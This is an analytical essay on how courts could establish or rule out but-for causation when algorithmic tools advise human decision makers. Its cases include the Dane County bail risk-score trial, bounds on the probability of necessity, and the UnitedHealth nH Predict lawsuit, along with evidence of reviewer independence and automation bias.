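Overall, cash bail was 0.4 percentage points more common when judges were shown the score, a difference well within what chance could produce. If someone sued over a cash bail decision, the score's maker could truthfully say that a randomised trial found the score had no significant effect on how often judges set cash bail.

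The other two rows show why this would be misleading. Judges who saw the score set cash bail more often when it recommended cash bail and less often when it recommended release. Compared with the rates in the group without the score, they set cash bail in about 28 more of the first kind of case and 21 fewer of the second, so the changes almost cancel out. Agreement between judges and the score rose by 5.6 points, from 69.9% to 75.5%, with a standard error of 2.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The score therefore changed at least about one decision in 18. It may have changed more, because any decisions that moved away from its advice would have reduced the increase in agreement.

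The average may also hide a difference between women and men. In counts published by Imai, Jiang and colleagues, judges set cash bail for 16% of women when they saw the score and 21% when they did not. For men, the figures were 28% and 26%. These differences could be due to chance, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

An equivalence test would not solve this problem, because large effects in opposite directions could still lie behind a small average.

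*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results after a two-year follow-up. The score moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with a rating of 5 for new crime, for example, judges set cash bail in 55% of cases with the score and 42% without it. But 28% of people in the group with the score committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, and there were no significant differences in missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended or racial fairness. The researchers wrote that the score "simply had no effect", referring to these later outcomes. Someone who spent a week in jail because of the score was still harmed by it, even if the score also sent someone else home a week earlier and the average stayed the same.

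Evidence from elsewhere is similar but weaker. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and concluded that the scores had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. Judges often overrode them, and in one laboratory study, advice from an algorithm changed participants' predictions in only 7% of cases. A review of 22 observational studies found small reductions in imprisonment, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report that judges in the Dane County trial followed the score 70% of the time when they saw it. In the published counts, however, judges agreed with the score 70% of the time when they had *not* seen it. This is the same confounding problem as in the Minab case, where most of the agreement between a reviewer and an AI can come from the facts that both respond to.

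### The probability of necessity

Suppose the score recommended cash bail for a woman, and the judge saw the recommendation and set cash bail. She could not pay, so she stayed in jail and lost her job. She sues the score's maker. Under the but-for test, she needs to know how likely it is that the judge would have released her if the judge had not seen the score.

This is the probability of necessity. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013), which dates from 2000, defines it as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a particular cause, given that both did occur. A trial measures how often the score changes decisions across all cases, but the probability of necessity concerns only cases like the woman's, in which the judge saw the score and set cash bail.

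Nobody can measure this probability directly, but the trial does limit what it can be. Every case in which the score recommends cash bail belongs to one of four types, according to what the judge would do under each condition:

| What the judge would do | Fewest decisions due to the score | Most decisions due to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Set cash bail with or without the score | 433 | 0 |
| Set cash bail only with the score | 83 | 516 |
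| Set cash bail only without the score | 0 | 433 |
| Release with or without the score | 484 | 51 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In both columns, judges set cash bail in 516 of 1,000 cases with the score (the first two rows) and in 433 without it (the first and third rows), which matches the 52% and 43% in the Dane County trial. The score made the difference in 83 of the 516 cash bail decisions, or 16%, in the left column, but in all 516 in the right column.

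The general limits follow from the same reasoning. Let p₁ be the rate of cash bail with the score and p₀ the rate without it. At most p₀ of the decisions would have been the same anyway, so at least p₁ − p₀ depended on the score. On the other hand, the score can have made the difference only in cases where the judge would otherwise have released the person, and these make up 1 − p₀ of the total. Dividing by p₁, because the question concerns only people who did receive cash bail, gives

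max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁.

For Dane County the lower limit is (0.516 − 0.433) / 0.516, or 16%. The upper limit is 100%, because 1 − p₀ is 57%, which is more than the 52% who received cash bail.

On this evidence, whichever side has the burden of proof loses. The woman cannot show that the score more likely than not made the difference, because the probability that it did could be as low as 16%. If the law reversed the burden, the maker would lose, because that probability could also be 90%. A larger trial would measure the two rates more precisely, but it would not help, because the range between 16% and 100% comes from not knowing how the same judge would have decided the same case with and without the score.

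### Monotonicity

The right column of the table describes very strange judges. In 433 of 1,000 cases, a recommendation to set cash bail would make them release someone for whom they would otherwise have set it. Monotonicity is the assumption that the AI's advice never pushes a reviewer in the direction opposite to the advice. If it holds, the third row of the table is zero, only the left column remains, and the probability of necessity is

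1 − p₀ / p₁ = 1 − 0.433 / 0.516 ≈ 16%.

This figure is subject to sampling error. The ratio of the two rates is 1.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.40, which gives an interval for the probability of necessity from about 2% to 28%. That whole interval is below 50%, so under monotonicity the maker would win even if it had to disprove causation by the usual civil standard. A court that had to be almost sure that the score made no difference might still rule against the maker.

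Monotonicity is plausible for many cases but unlikely to hold in all of them. The Dane County printout included the criminal history behind the score. A judge ready to set cash bail might read it, see that the high rating came from a few old missed court dates, and release the person. The lawyers also received the printout, so a defence lawyer could point out weaknesses the judge would otherwise miss. Some reviewers may also distrust software and react against it.

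The assumption does not have to hold exactly, though. If the advice backfires in a share c of all cases, the probability of necessity becomes (p₁ − p₀ + c) / p₁:

| Cases in which advice to set cash bail leads to release | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 17.5% | 50% |
| 25% | 65% |

The woman's claim is more likely than not only if the advice backfires in more than one case in six. If sampling error hid part of the score's effect, a rate of about one in nine might be enough. An expert could reasonably tell a court that even the lower rate is improbable, but would need evidence of how judges react to the score, such as interviews or experiments. If the burden of proof is reversed, the maker has to supply that evidence.

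The trial can disprove monotonicity but not prove it. If judges shown a recommendation for cash bail set it less often in some large group of cases, the advice must have backfired in some of them. Tian and Pearl add a check that uses records of ordinary practice, where judges see the AI's output only some of the time. If monotonicity holds, the ordinary rate of cash bail must lie between the trial's rates with and without that output. Passing both checks only weakly supports monotonicity, because the advice could backfire often and still be outnumbered by cases where it led judges to set cash bail.

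Chance raises a deeper difficulty. A judge's decision may depend partly on passing circumstances, such as tiredness or the previous hearing, and it is unclear whether a court imagining the same case without the score should imagine the same tired judge. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) discusses models in which such random influences differ between the real and the imagined world. Suppose that all the Dane County cases were alike and the judge's decision in each was like a fresh draw from a lottery. Judges without the score released 57% of people, so the probability that the woman would have been released without it would also be 57%, which would be enough for her to win.

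But this result would be the same if the printout had been blank. It includes differences that come from the judge's mood and circumstances, so a court asking about the score's effect should hold that mood and those circumstances fixed. Dawid and Musio consider the choice of what to hold fixed "a matter of imagination rather than science", and a defendant's expert should state that choice openly.

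### When the outcome was nearly certain anyway

A defendant can win without assuming monotonicity if the harmful decision was very likely even without the AI. Suppose judges set cash bail in 92% of a certain kind of case with the score and 90% without it. The score can have caused cash bail only in the 10% of cases where judges would otherwise have released the person. Even if it did so in all of them, they would make up only 10 of every 92 cash bail decisions, or about 11%.

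In general, the upper limit falls below 50% when 1 − p₀ is less than half of p₁. If the AI leaves the rate of harmful decisions unchanged, that rate has to be above two-thirds. Real trials include cases like this:

| Trial and decision | Rate with the score | Rate without it | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County: score recommended cash bail, judge set it | 52% | 43% | 16% to 100% |
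| Dane County: score recommended release, judge released | 89% | 85% | 4% to 17% |
| Utah: score recommended against release, judge set cash bail | 84% | 85% | 0% to 17% |

The Utah figures come from a later trial of the same score, with 9,855 cases. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used that trial to test a new kind of risk assessment. Utah judges decided from paper files without a hearing and were harsher than the score. About 85% of the people whom the score recommended against releasing would have received cash bail anyway. If one of them sued, the maker could show that the score very probably made no difference, whatever anyone assumed about backfires.

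This kind of proof is rarely available in medicine. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) points out that the upper limit on the probability of causation usually falls below 100% only if the outcome is common both with and without the suspected cause. Most drug injuries are too rare for that, but refusals are often common enough. If 12 in 13 applicants would have failed to get an offer without AI, in line with the offer rate on Workday's platform, and the rate with AI was similar, then at most about 8% of the unsuccessful applicants could have missed an offer because of the AI. A rejected applicant with only these averages as evidence would lose even if the burden of proof were reversed. The same figures would not help the vendor against a claim that the AI had prevented the applicant from getting an interview, because interviews are more common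 than offers.

Similarly, the 17% limit for Dane County applies to releases on average, so it may not hold for a case where the score recommended release, the judge released a man, and he injured someone. In the 613 cases where judges saw a recommendation to release, the score could have produced up to 91 of the 543 releases. If a quarter of the 543 people, about 136, went on to commit a crime, all 91 could in principle be among them. The score would then have made the difference in two-thirds of the releases that ended in a crime.

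Comparing new-crime rates is no more informative. The rate was 28% with the score and 27% without it, so the probability that a given crime depended on the score could be anywhere from 4% to 100%. Evidence about how the bail decision affects crime can narrow this range. Griffin and colleagues estimate that cash bail would deter only about 5% of arrested people from misconduct such as a new crime or a missed court date. If that is right, at most about 5 of every 28 crimes, or 18%, depended on the bail decision. The score could affect crime only through that decision, so it could have been a but-for cause of at most about 18% of the crimes. The researchers warn that their explanation is only a best guess, and a court would need to examine the 5% estimate before relying on it.

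### Combining a trial with records of ordinary use

Tian and Pearl show that a trial becomes more informative when someone adds records of what people do outside it. Suppose judges can choose whether to open the score. Among 1,000 ordinary cases in which it recommends cash bail, they behave as follows:

| | Cash bail | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge opened the score | 400 | 100 | 500 |
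| Judge did not open it | 80 | 420 | 500 |

These figures prove little by themselves, because judges may open the score mainly in serious cases. But suppose a trial in the same court has shown that judges without the score would set cash bail in 43% of all such cases, or 430 of the 1,000. The judge did not open the score in 80 of these, so the other 350 must be among the 500 in which the judge did. Without the score, the judge would have released the person in the remaining 150 of those 500 cases.

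Judges who opened the score set cash bail 400 times. Between 50 (400 − 350) and 150 of those decisions depended on the score, or 12.5% to 37.5%. The trial alone would have left the upper limit at 100%. By adding the ordinary records, the defendant can show that the score probably made no difference, without assuming monotonicity.

In symbols, the limits are

lower: [P(cash bail) − p₀] / P(opened and cash bail), or 0 if this is negative

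upper: [(1 − p₀) − P(unopened and released)] / P(opened and cash bail), or 1 if this is greater,

where each P is a share of all ordinary cases.

The same method can help a claimant. In Tian and Pearl's invented example, a man dies after taking a painkiller, and the manufacturer cites a trial in which 16 of 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it. Taken alone, the trial suggests only a 12.5% probability that the drug killed him, assuming that it never prevents a death. But outside the trial, where people choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. At the trial's rate of 14 per 1,000, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The non-users account for all 28 deaths, so both users who died would have survived without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 100%.

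Tian and Pearl chose their numbers to make the result dramatic, and with real data, sampling error would make it less precise. The method also requires the trial and the ordinary cases to come from the same population. Most importantly, reviewers must sometimes decide without the AI. If they always see its output, the combined limits are the same as those from the trial alone. The records must also show whether the reviewer opened the output, which many systems do not log.

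*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) notes that even the combined limits are often too wide for practical decisions and proposes narrowing them with whatever is known about how the variables affect one another.

### The choice of comparison group

All of these calculations treat the claimant as a typical member of the group in the trial. Dawid and Musio call this assumption exchangeability. It can fail badly, as an invented breakdown of figures close to Dane County's shows:

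| | Cash bail with the score | Cash bail without it | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 people with serious charges | 405 (90%) | 396 (88%) | 2% to 13% |
| 550 people with minor charges | 110 (20%) | 37 (7%) | 66% to 100% |
| All 1,000 people | 515 (52%) | 433 (43%) | 16% to 100% |

Under either burden of proof, someone with a serious charge would lose and someone with a minor charge would win. If the court looked only at the total, it would get the same uninformative range for both. Each side therefore has an incentive to define the group in its own favour.

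The breakdown helps even when nobody knows what charge the claimant faced. The score can have made the difference for at most 54 people with serious charges (450 − 396) and at most the 110 people with minor charges who received cash bail. That is 164 of the 515 people in the group, so the upper limit for a member whose charge is unknown is 32% instead of 100%. In *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, Kuroki and Cai (2012) use background characteristics to derive narrower limits of this kind. A defendant who has to disprove causation should therefore publish the trial's results by type of case. The analyst should fix the groups before seeing the results, as with the margin in an equivalence test, because an analyst who tries many breakdowns will eventually find a favourable one by chance.

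Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, studied causal chains in which each step affects only the next, and found that even ideal data on every step may narrow the limits only modestly. In a bail case, an intermediate step might be the judge's own estimate of risk after reading the printout. If researchers measured that estimate in the randomised trial but nobody recorded it in the claimant's case, the data could lower the upper limit but would leave the lower limit unchanged.

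In the real trial, the lower limit also depends on which group is used for comparison. Someone with a rating of 5 for new crime could use the cash bail rates for that rating, which were 55% with the score and 42% without. The lower limit would then be 24% instead of 16%. It also depends on how the outcome is defined. For the same rating, judges set high cash bail in 25% of cases with the score and 23% without, so the lower limit for someone complaining specifically of high bail is only 8%.

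The trial's groups leave out some claimants, because the published counts include only each person's first hearing in the study. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) reports that 968 people in a larger set of 4,445 from Dane County had at least two cases, and warns that results from first cases may not hold for the whole population. A judge might give the score more or less weight when the same person returns. The 2017 to 2019 trial of this score is even weaker evidence about a recent language model that explains its recommendations in fluent prose.

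The cases without the score may also be an imperfect baseline, because the same judges decided the cases with it. A judge who has seen hundreds of printouts may learn which people tend to be scored as dangerous and apply the same pattern when there is no printout. The trial would then understate the difference between using the score and never having had it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used simulations based on the Dane County data to examine how judges' behaviour across cases can bias the estimated effect. One remedy is to randomise by judge instead of by case, so that some judges never see the score during the trial, but this requires many more judges.

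Finally, a trial that compares a score with no score uses the wrong baseline for a claim that the product was defective. If a bug had raised the woman's rating from 3 to 5, the relevant trial would show some judges the faulty rating and others the correct one. Running that trial on real defendants would be unethical, so researchers would have to use past files or simulated hearings, where judges may behave differently. Evidence of how much her judge relied on the score would also be closer to her case than an average over many judges.

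### The doubling of risk

Courts have long faced this problem in cases about drugs, radiation and toxic chemicals. Many use a shortcut, treating an exposure as the probable cause of an exposed person's disease if it at least doubles the risk of that disease. *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists such decisions, including *Cook v. United States* (1982), which concerned people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. The court reasoned that if vaccination more than doubled the risk, there was a better than 50% chance that it had caused a given case.

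The arithmetic is the lower limit for the probability of necessity written in another way. If the risk ratio, p₁ / p₀, is RR, the lower limit is

1 − 1 / RR,

which exceeds 50% when RR is greater than 2. So a claimant who proves a doubling has proved causation by the civil standard, provided that the study was free of confounding and the claimant resembles the people in it. Tian and Pearl therefore describe the rule as a conservative reading of "more probable than not".

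A ratio below 2 means only that the *lower* limit on the probability of causation is under 50%. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg warn against concluding that the probability itself is under 50%. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, makes the same point and adds that courts should weigh such figures alongside the other evidence. A court that treated the Dane County ratio of 1.19 as proof that the score was probably not the cause would be implicitly assuming monotonicity.

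The rule also works poorly for common outcomes. If judges set cash bail in 60% of cases without the score, no score could double that rate. If the rate rises to 90% with the score, the ratio is only 1.5 and the probability of necessity is between 33% and 44%, so the claimant should lose under the but-for test. But if the rates are 55% and 80%, the ratio is still below 2 and the range is 31% to 56%, which includes 50%, so the question remains open.

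The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland raised a more fundamental objection in the late 1980s. Exposure may bring forward a disease that would have occurred later anyway. A study that counts cases at the end may find almost no excess, even though the exposure harmed everyone who fell ill. Höfler's *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* therefore treats something as a cause if, without it, the outcome would not have happened or would have happened later. It also describes equating the excess rate with the probability of causation as a common fallacy. The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for American judges, also warns that doubling is unreliable when exposure speeds up the onset of disease.

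Timing matters for AI as well. Suppose an AI advises an insurer when to stop paying for nursing care. Without the AI, the insurer would stop paying for 10 of 100 patients on each day from day 21 to day 30. With it, every patient loses payment one day earlier. Either way, the insurer has stopped paying for all 100 patients by day 30. The ratio is therefore 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, even though every patient lost a day of paid care because of the AI.

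*ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), a post on the legal blog Tortini, replies that researchers can calculate the ratio within specific periods after exposure. This often helps. In the nursing example, payments stop on day 20 only with the AI, so the ratio for that day shows the AI's effect. But among patients still covered on each day from 21 to 28, the chance of losing payment is only 1.1 to 1.5 times as high with the AI as without it. A court applying the doubling rule to those days would reject every claim, even though the AI had sped up every decision.

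Another post on the blog, *Contra Parascandola's Reduction of Specific Causation to Risk*, argues that the objection assumes a more complicated causal process for which claimants usually have no evidence. This is a fair answer when the claimant has the burden of proof. Someone who says the exposure brought the harm forward, or hurt some people while protecting others, should have to give a reason to believe it. American courts disagree about how far to take this. In 1999 and 2002, federal appeals courts rejected trial courts' use of the doubling rule in radiation cases over Three Mile Island and the Hanford nuclear site.

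If the defendant has the burden of proof, the same answer counts against it. A company that cites a risk ratio of 1.19 must then give reasons to believe that its AI did not hasten decisions and seldom pushed reviewers in the opposite direction. In Dane County, that would require studying how judges responded to the printouts, because the counts of cash bail decisions cannot establish either point.

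## Evidence that the human reviewer decided independently

Even a good trial like the one in Dane County does not show what a particular reviewer did in a particular case. A defendant can offer evidence about the reviewer, such as testimony that a qualified person examined the case and did not rely on the AI. This is UnitedHealth's main defence in a lawsuit over its denials of nursing care. But to show that the AI made no difference, the insurer needs evidence about every step the AI could have influenced, including those before the reviewer saw the case.

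### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His Medicare Advantage plan, a privately run version of the American public insurance for older people, covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (2026), a newsletter article by a critic of the insurance industry. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023.

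The dispute is about nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with past patients to estimate, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a nursing facility. It belongs to naviHealth, a company UnitedHealth bought in 2020 that reviews care after hospital stays for several insurers. In *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), the patients' lawyers claim that the tool's "recommendations" dictate coverage decisions in practice, and that the company disciplines or dismisses employees who deviate from them.

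UnitedHealth denies this. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the process for a patient already in a nursing facility works like this:

```
nH Predict estimates the length of the stay
   → a care coordinator uses the estimate to help set a review date
      → at the review, the coordinator approves more care or refers the case
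         → a physician approves or denies the referred case
```

Coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists or similar professionals, may approve care, but only physicians may deny it. UnitedHealth says the physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient "without relying on nH Predict", and that coordinators are responsible for the review dates and set them using their own clinical judgement.

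In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the patients' claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two claims based on the insurance contract to proceed. These depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the patients could prove a breach without proving that anyone would have received more care.

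Causation matters again when the plaintiffs seek damages. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) concerns their theory that members overpaid for their insurance because UnitedHealth used the AI tool. If the court accepts this theory, nobody will have to work out what would have happened to each patient without the tool. UnitedHealth has responded by adding the filed-rate defence, under which courts generally may not award damages that would effectively change a price regulators have accepted.

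### How the tool can affect a physician who never sees it

Suppose nH Predict estimates that a woman recovering from a hip fracture will stay for 16 days, so the coordinator schedules a review for day 16. At the review, the coordinator is unsure whether the woman still qualifies and refers the case to a physician who has never seen the estimate. The physician reads her records, concludes that she no longer needs daily skilled care, and ends her coverage. Without the estimate, the coordinator would have scheduled the review for day 21, and the same physician would have ended coverage then.

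The physician decided independently, but under the but-for test, the tool still caused the woman to lose five days of care, though it did not cause the eventual end of her coverage. UnitedHealth could truthfully say that the physician would have reached the same conclusion without the tool, but that would not be a defense to a claim for the five days.

The tool could also influence which cases reach a physician. Suppose coordinators refer 300 of 1,000 patients when they see the tool's estimates, but only 200 when they don't. If physicians deny 60% of referred cases, there are 180 denials with the tool and 120 without it. The tool causes 60 people to lose coverage, even though the physicians never see its output. A study of the physicians alone would miss this effect, because they deny 60% of cases either way. If they denied only 20 of the extra 100 patients, their independent review would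 reduce the tool's effect from 60 denials to 20.

More frequent reviews create a similar risk. If physicians wrongly end coverage in 5% of reviews, a patient's risk of a wrongful denial rises from 5% with one review to about 26% with six.

UnitedHealth could plausibly reply that Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway, so the tool may hardly change when reviews take place. An analyst could test this by checking whether review dates follow the tool's estimates more closely than the patients' medical condition would explain. Another plausible reply is that a physician who applies the criteria correctly denies only care that Medicare does not cover, so an earlier review takes away nothing the patient was entitled to. That may be a good legal defence, but UnitedHealth would be conceding that the tool could have changed the outcome.

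The physician's testimony is relevant only to the final step, so even completely convincing testimony would not be enough if the insurer had to disprove causation. If the patients have to prove causation, they need evidence that the tool changed the dates or the referrals.

### The rise in denials after 2019

The patients' lawyers point to figures from a 2024 report by Senate investigators, which show that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, denied 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. But naviHealth started reviewing nursing care for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, and the company began using nH Predict at the same time. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the new firm, which may have had stricter managers or different instructions. UnitedHealthcare was also investing in other predictive software during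 these years, and Medicare temporarily relaxed some rules because of the pandemic.

The figures also count only requests for approval before admission, known as prior authorisation, whereas seven of the eight named patients complain that they lost coverage after their stay had begun.

UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorisation in May 2023. If the tool had been causing many denials, the denial rate should have fallen after that unless something else pushed it up. In a July letter to the company, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) reported that UnitedHealthcare denied 12.6% of requests for nursing facilities in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024. This is some evidence that the tool made little difference to admissions. The evidence is limited because it relies on the company's account of when coordinators stopped using the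 tool, and because staff may have kept habits they formed while using it.

Other figures for June 2024 also suggest that an insurer can have a high denial rate without the tool. According to the American Hospital Association (AHA), naviHealth denied 14% of requests for nursing facilities, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. According to the senators' letter, UnitedHealthcare denied 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which provide more intensive therapy, while 16 smaller insurers denied an average of 41%. UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict for these facilities. A court could not use these figures to determine how the tool affected patients whose coverage ended during a stay.

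### The comparison group that the court excluded

The rehabilitation facilities could help separate the tool's effect from the firm's. Suppose that after naviHealth took over, the share of patients who lost coverage early rose from 10% to 20% in nursing facilities, where it used the tool, and from 10% to 17% in rehabilitation facilities, where it did not. The seven-point rise in rehabilitation facilities would estimate the new firm's effect, and the additional three points in nursing facilities would estimate the tool's. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two rates would have changed by the same amount without the tool. That is uncertain here because the two kinds of facility treat different patients.

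The patients asked for documents about rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused the request in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, because UnitedHealth had provided evidence that it did not use the tool at those facilities and the patients had offered no evidence that it did. She concluded that the documents were irrelevant to the contract claims. However, the tool's absence would make these facilities useful for a causal comparison.

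Elkins also refused access to the tool's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines. Without these, it is harder to show that an estimate was wrong, but they matter less for showing whether staff followed it. But she ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce policies going back to 2017, and evaluations and disciplinary records for the coordinators and physicians who make recommendations about this care. These could show whether staff had reason to fear disagreeing with the tool.

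No court has yet decided whether the case can proceed as a class action. The docket kept by Georgetown Law listed no motion for class certification as of 12 October 2026. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set a deadline of 31 December for that motion and listed December 2027 as the date the case was expected to be ready for trial. Those dates may have changed, because on 1 September Elkins gave the patients' experts until 14 October and told both sides to propose new dates for other deadlines, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026).

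UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) opposes a class action on the grounds that the claims involve "highly individualized facts and circumstances". If the court agrees, each patient will need evidence about their own reviews, and the company holds most of that evidence.

### Common signs of independence

Companies often cite the rate at which reviewers override an AI. A rate of 5%, meaning 95% agreement, might look like proof that reviewers defer to the software. But it is equally consistent with no influence:

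| Out of 1,000 cases | Physician who copies the tool | Physician who never sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that match the tool's answer | 950 | 950 |
| Decisions that would have matched it anyway | 700 | 950 |
| Decisions the tool changed | 250 | 0 |

The first physician copies the tool's estimate except in 50 cases where the patient had a fall after the estimate and company rules require more care. The second reads the same medical records that the tool uses and usually reaches the same answer. The last two rows distinguish the two physicians, but ordinary records contain only the figures in the first row. A higher override rate wouldn't prove independence either, because a reviewer might override the tool in easy cases and follow it in hard ones.

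Very short review times are more informative than long ones. Potter describes a separate lawsuit alleging that a system at the insurer Cigna let physicians deny claims in batches, at about one per second. Nobody can read a medical file in a second, so if the allegation is true, whatever sorted the claims into the batch effectively made the decision. A long review is weaker evidence that the physician decided independently, because a physician can spend ten minutes looking for reasons to support an answer the software has already given.

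Staff targets can show that an organisation wanted its employees to follow the tool. According to Potter's summary of reporting by the news site STAT, naviHealth set a target in 2023 to keep stays within 1% of the tool's projected days, or about five hours for a 20-day stay. UnitedHealth denies the patients' allegations about discipline, but if coordinators were disciplined for missing such a target, they had a strong reason to schedule reviews and make referrals to meet it. The target would not show that physicians followed the tool or that the tool shortened a particular patient's stay.

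Training is weaker evidence. UnitedHealth says that its physicians receive eight to twelve weeks of training, including practice in applying Medicare's criteria. This makes it more plausible that they can decide without the tool but doesn't show that they do. The company has about 2,000 coordinators and only 122 of these physicians, so most of the people involved work at the stage where the company admits to using the tool.

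Reversals on appeal are evidence about whether denials were correct, not about what caused them. PALTmed (2026), an association for long-term care professionals, summarises *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). Nineteen insurance groups denied 12% of requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of these denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those they reconsidered. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7%, according to the senators.

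These rates can't be applied to all denials, because people don't choose at random which denials to appeal. Of every 1,200 denials, about 216 led to an appeal and 205 to a reversal. If each reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17% of the denials were wrong, but the true share could be anywhere up to 99%. The "90% error rate" often quoted in news about nH Predict has the same problem. It comes from the patients' complaint, in which the patients also say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

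An insurer may also reverse a denial because it has received new documents or wants to avoid a dispute, and a tired physician can make mistakes without software. Reversals would be better evidence of the tool's influence if they were much more common among patients for whom it had predicted an unusually short stay.

### Recording a judgement before the reviewer sees the output

The most direct way to find out what a reviewer would have decided without the AI is to ask before showing them its output. If a physician records "deny" before opening the AI's recommendation, the recommendation is very unlikely to have been a but-for cause of the denial. If the physician records "approve" and changes it to "deny" after reading the recommendation, the recommendation probably was a but-for cause.

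When the judgement is a number, researchers use a measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a physician thinks a patient needs 24 days of care, the tool's estimate is 16, and the physician settles on 18. The weight is (18 − 24) / (16 − 24) = 0.75, so the physician moved three-quarters of the way towards the tool's estimate. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect on the physician's estimate, and 1 means the physician adopted it completely. In an experiment in *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), people guessed how heavy a stranger was from a photograph. They gave the same advice an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people.

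Some of the change in the estimate may come from thinking about the case again. If physicians who simply reread the file would change their estimate from 24 days to 22, only four of the six days are due to the tool, and its weight is 0.5. A study therefore needs a comparison group that gives two estimates without advice. The formula also divides by zero when the first estimate equals the advice. As with the judges in Dane County, long use of the tool may already have shaped the first estimate.

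The human's judgement has to be recorded at the step where the AI could have an effect. In the nursing cases, a physician's first judgement on day 16 would not show why the review took place that day. The coordinator would have to write down a proposed review date before seeing the tool's estimate, and then note whether to refer the case before comparing the patient's progress with that estimate.

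### Planting wrong answers

An organisation that did not record first judgements can still test its reviewers by secretly inserting wrong outputs. Airport security services similarly project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to check that staff are paying attention. In the example of the two physicians, suppose someone reversed the tool's answer in 100 typical cases. The physician who copies it would still agree with it about 95 times, while the one who never sees it would agree only about 5 times.

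Such a test needs enough planted errors to rule out a high rate of accepting them. If a physician catches all 20 planted errors, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 errors, that limit falls to 3%. The errors must also resemble the ones the AI really makes. A physician who notices that the tool has recommended two days of care after a stroke might not notice a recommendation of 16 days instead of 21. Testing on live cases could harm patients, so the company would have to use old files or stop the wrong decisions before they took effect. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also be more careful than usual.

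Results from tests with planted errors describe how a reviewer usually behaves, so they are more useful for ruling out the AI's influence than for proving it in one case. If a physician accepts almost no planted errors, the AI probably did not determine any particular decision by that physician. If the physician accepts 40% of them, a patient still has to show that the physician deferred to the AI in that patient's case.

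### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other information shows that the advice is wrong. Recent experiments have found it in experts and lay people, but its size depends heavily on the task.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed the bias even when they considered the recommendations poor or unimportant. A recruiter's sincere statement that the AI did not matter is therefore weak evidence that the recruiter decided independently.

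Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure* (Rosbach and colleagues, 2025), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but the researchers measured a 7% rate of automation bias, which they defined as experts abandoning a correct first judgement after wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

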